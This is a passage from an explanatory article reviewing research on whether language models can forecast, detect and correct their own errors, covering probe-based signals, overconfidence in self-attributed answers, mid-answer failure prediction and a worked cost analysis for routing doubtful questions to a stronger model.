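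Part of the gap between the stages comes from chance, because Qwen's answers varied from run to run. Ni and colleagues add that the two versions of the network also had different training targets. The early version learned to predict the share of eight attempts that succeeded. The later version learned to predict the same share for correct answers but zero for wrong ones. Seeing the answer therefore doesn't account for the whole gap.

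The model's stated confidence, given with its answer, had an average AUROC of 0.723 in mathematics and 0.612 on factual questions. The network scored higher before the model had written anything, so the method used to obtain an estimate can matter as much as its timing.

The early version was also far faster. On eight questions from each of five mathematics tests, its average time per test ranged from 25 to 44 milliseconds, while the later version's ranged from 58 to 230 seconds. Writing the answer took up nearly all of the later version's time, since the network itself takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Software that processes many questions at once reduces the average time per answer. In another measurement, the researchers produced 500 answers this way at an average of 0.37 seconds each.

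### How a model can recognise its own mistake

It isn't obvious that a model should be able to reject its own answer. If the model judged a temperature-zero answer by the same probabilities that produced it, it would always accept the answer.

People can fail to recall a name and still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, propose that models have something similar, a second evaluation that starts once the answer is complete. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions at temperature zero, showed it each answer, asked whether that answer was correct, and then asked for a second answer.

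Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at first. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so its post-answer error recall was about 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%. For every 1,000 questions, it rejected about 78 of 245 wrong answers and 15 of 755 correct ones, which gives a precision of about 84%. Gemma tended to confirm its own answers even when they were wrong, but it rejected wrong answers more often when the researchers had supplied them, especially implausible ones.

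Gemma's stated confidence predicted which errors it would reject with an AUROC of 0.74, while the probabilities of the answer's tokens predicted them about as well as chance (0.48). This supports the idea that the model evaluates its answer a second time, because a repeat of the first evaluation would have followed the token probabilities.

Kumaran and colleagues traced the model's evaluation of its answer to the line break that follows the answer, which the model processes before the instruction to check. A probe there predicted, with an AUROC of 0.986, whether Gemma would approve its answer. This does not mean the probe detects errors equally well, because Gemma approved two-thirds of its errors.

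To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers blurred the answer in the checking prompt. Gemma's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones fell from a d′ of 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the activations at the line break in one middle layer raised d′ to 0.89. Removing the signal there had no effect when the rest of the prompt was intact, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much the same information.

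The later signal also seems to contain information that a forecast lacks. The researchers built a probe to estimate P(IK), the chance that the model knows the answer, and combined its estimate with the model's visible signs of confidence. Adding the activations at the line break still improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer and whether the new one would be right. This test was about what Gemma did next, so it doesn't directly show how many more errors the later signal would catch.

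Detecting an error is easier than fixing it. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, a net reduction in errors of about 15%.

### How the answer can mislead

A model may also trust an answer simply because it seems to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on multiple-choice exam questions with six open models. They asked each model how likely each of the four options was to be correct, presenting the option once as the model's own reply and once as the user's.

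The models were more confident in options presented as their own than in options from the user, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidence in all four should add up to 100%. The average total was 135% to 243% when the options came from the user and 198% to 315% when they appeared to be the model's own.

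The position of the answer may not be the only cause. For stated percentages, the prompts also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which could matter by itself. Kale's later prompt also used "your answer", so some of the overconfidence he found may have come from that wording.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend showing the model its answer as if the user had written it, which improved calibration at no extra cost. They don't report AUROC, so the change may only lower confidence in right and wrong answers equally, in which case an operator could get the same benefit by raising the cut-off. Some evidence suggests it does more, because the models gave some wrong options almost no chance of being correct when the user offered them, but up to 60% when the options seemed to be their own.

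A model that tends to approve its own answers can miss almost all of its errors. *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on riddles in Indian languages. The model endorsed all its correct answers but rejected only 4.34% of its wrong ones, which is its post-answer error recall. Its false-alarm rate was therefore zero and its precision was perfect, even though it missed nearly 96% of its errors.

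Gemini gave its verdicts after seeing the answers, so this result is not direct evidence about its forecasts. Before answering, it might have flagged more of these errors or none. Claude's results on logic puzzles suggest that forecasts aren't always weaker than verdicts given after the answer, and on software repairs the early forecasts had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary reviews of the finished work.

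### The knowing-saying gap

A model's activations can also contain clear evidence of an error even when the model expresses no doubt. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted mistakes in arithmetic problems of two to four steps, for example by making the result of the first step ten times too large and having the model continue from there. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

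A linear probe distinguished problems with a planted mistake from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case, and it still worked on kinds of mistake it had not seen in training. The models' replies gave almost no sign that anything was wrong. Without extended reasoning, none of the models hedged in any of its 258 replies. When the researchers required a confidence score, the models almost always chose one of the two ends of the scale, and they were wrong about equally often at both.

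A probe that detects a mistake cannot necessarily predict whether the final answer will be wrong. When Goel and colleagues used the same probe to predict which planted mistakes would lead to a wrong final answer, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

The second result is less firm than the first. Every problem in the failure test contained a planted mistake, so a probe that reacts strongly to all such mistakes would barely distinguish between them. A probe trained on final failures might have done better. The sample was probably small too. The reported percentages are consistent with 86 problems per condition, and the models solved at most 31% of the clean ones, so at most about 27 problems could have turned from right to wrong.

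Acting on the probe's error predictions helped only a little. The safest method had the model write several versions of a step and kept the one the probe scored as least likely to be an error. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. Replacing the earlier step made correct answers wrong nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones.

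### Partway through the answer

An operator can also predict failure while the model is still writing its answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu's method, Gnosis, tracks a model's activations and attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on the others) as the answer grows. It needs at least part of an answer to work with, although the title of their paper, *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, might suggest a pre-answer forecast.

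For the smallest model they tested, a Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, Gnosis clearly beat a simpler probe that reads only the final token of the answer:

| Questions | AUROC, final token only | AUROC, Gnosis | Implied error recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.86 | 0.95 | 60% → 85% |
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.87 | 31% → 62% |
| Academic knowledge | 0.69 | 0.80 | 28% → 46% |

Signs of failure therefore seem to be spread along the answer, and a single reading at the end misses many of them. They also appear early. On mathematics and trivia, Gnosis came close to its full accuracy with only the first 40% of the answer, although Ghasemabadi and Niu had trained it only on complete answers.

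Stopping a failing answer at that point would avoid generating up to 60% of its text. By then, a model that reasons at length may already have found its solution and be checking it, so the first 40% of the text can contain much more than 40% of the work. The researchers also excluded answers that never reached a valid conclusion, which are among those an operator would most like to stop.

### When the weaker warning is worth more

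Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions for $1 each and gets 200 wrong. A stronger model can answer any of the questions correctly for $2. Suppose also that warnings have an error recall of 43% before the answer and 66% after it, both at a false-alarm rate of 10%, as Ni and colleagues' mathematics results imply.

The early warnings flag 86 errors and 80 questions that the model would have got right. The operator sends these 166 straight to the stronger model, which saves $166 on the first model's answers but leaves 114 errors. The later warnings flag 132 errors and 80 correct answers. They leave only 68 errors, but the operator has already paid for all 1,000 answers. The total cost depends on how much harm an uncaught error does:

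| Cost of an uncaught error | No warnings | Early warnings | Later warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1,800 | $1,622 | $1,696 |
| $20 | $5,000 | $3,446 | $2,784 |
| $20, and the harm is done as soon as the model answers | $5,000 | $3,446 | $5,000 |

More generally, let a be the price of the model's answer, h the price of the stronger model's and M the cost of an uncaught error. The early warnings are cheaper when

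834a + 166h + 114M < 1,000a + 212h + 68M,

which simplifies to M < h + 3.6a. In this example the dividing line is about $5.60. Long, expensive answers raise it, because each early flag then saves more. A forecast that is much weaker than the later judgement lowers it.

The last row of the table is the strongest case for forecasting. Even an excellent review can't prevent harm that has already happened, so a mediocre forecast is more useful there.

 

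When mistakes can be undone, an operator can use the forecast to send the most doubtful questions elsewhere, then check the remaining answers as they arrive. The later check adds little if it mostly catches errors that the forecast had already flagged. Neither Kale nor Ni and colleagues report how many errors only one of the two methods would catch.
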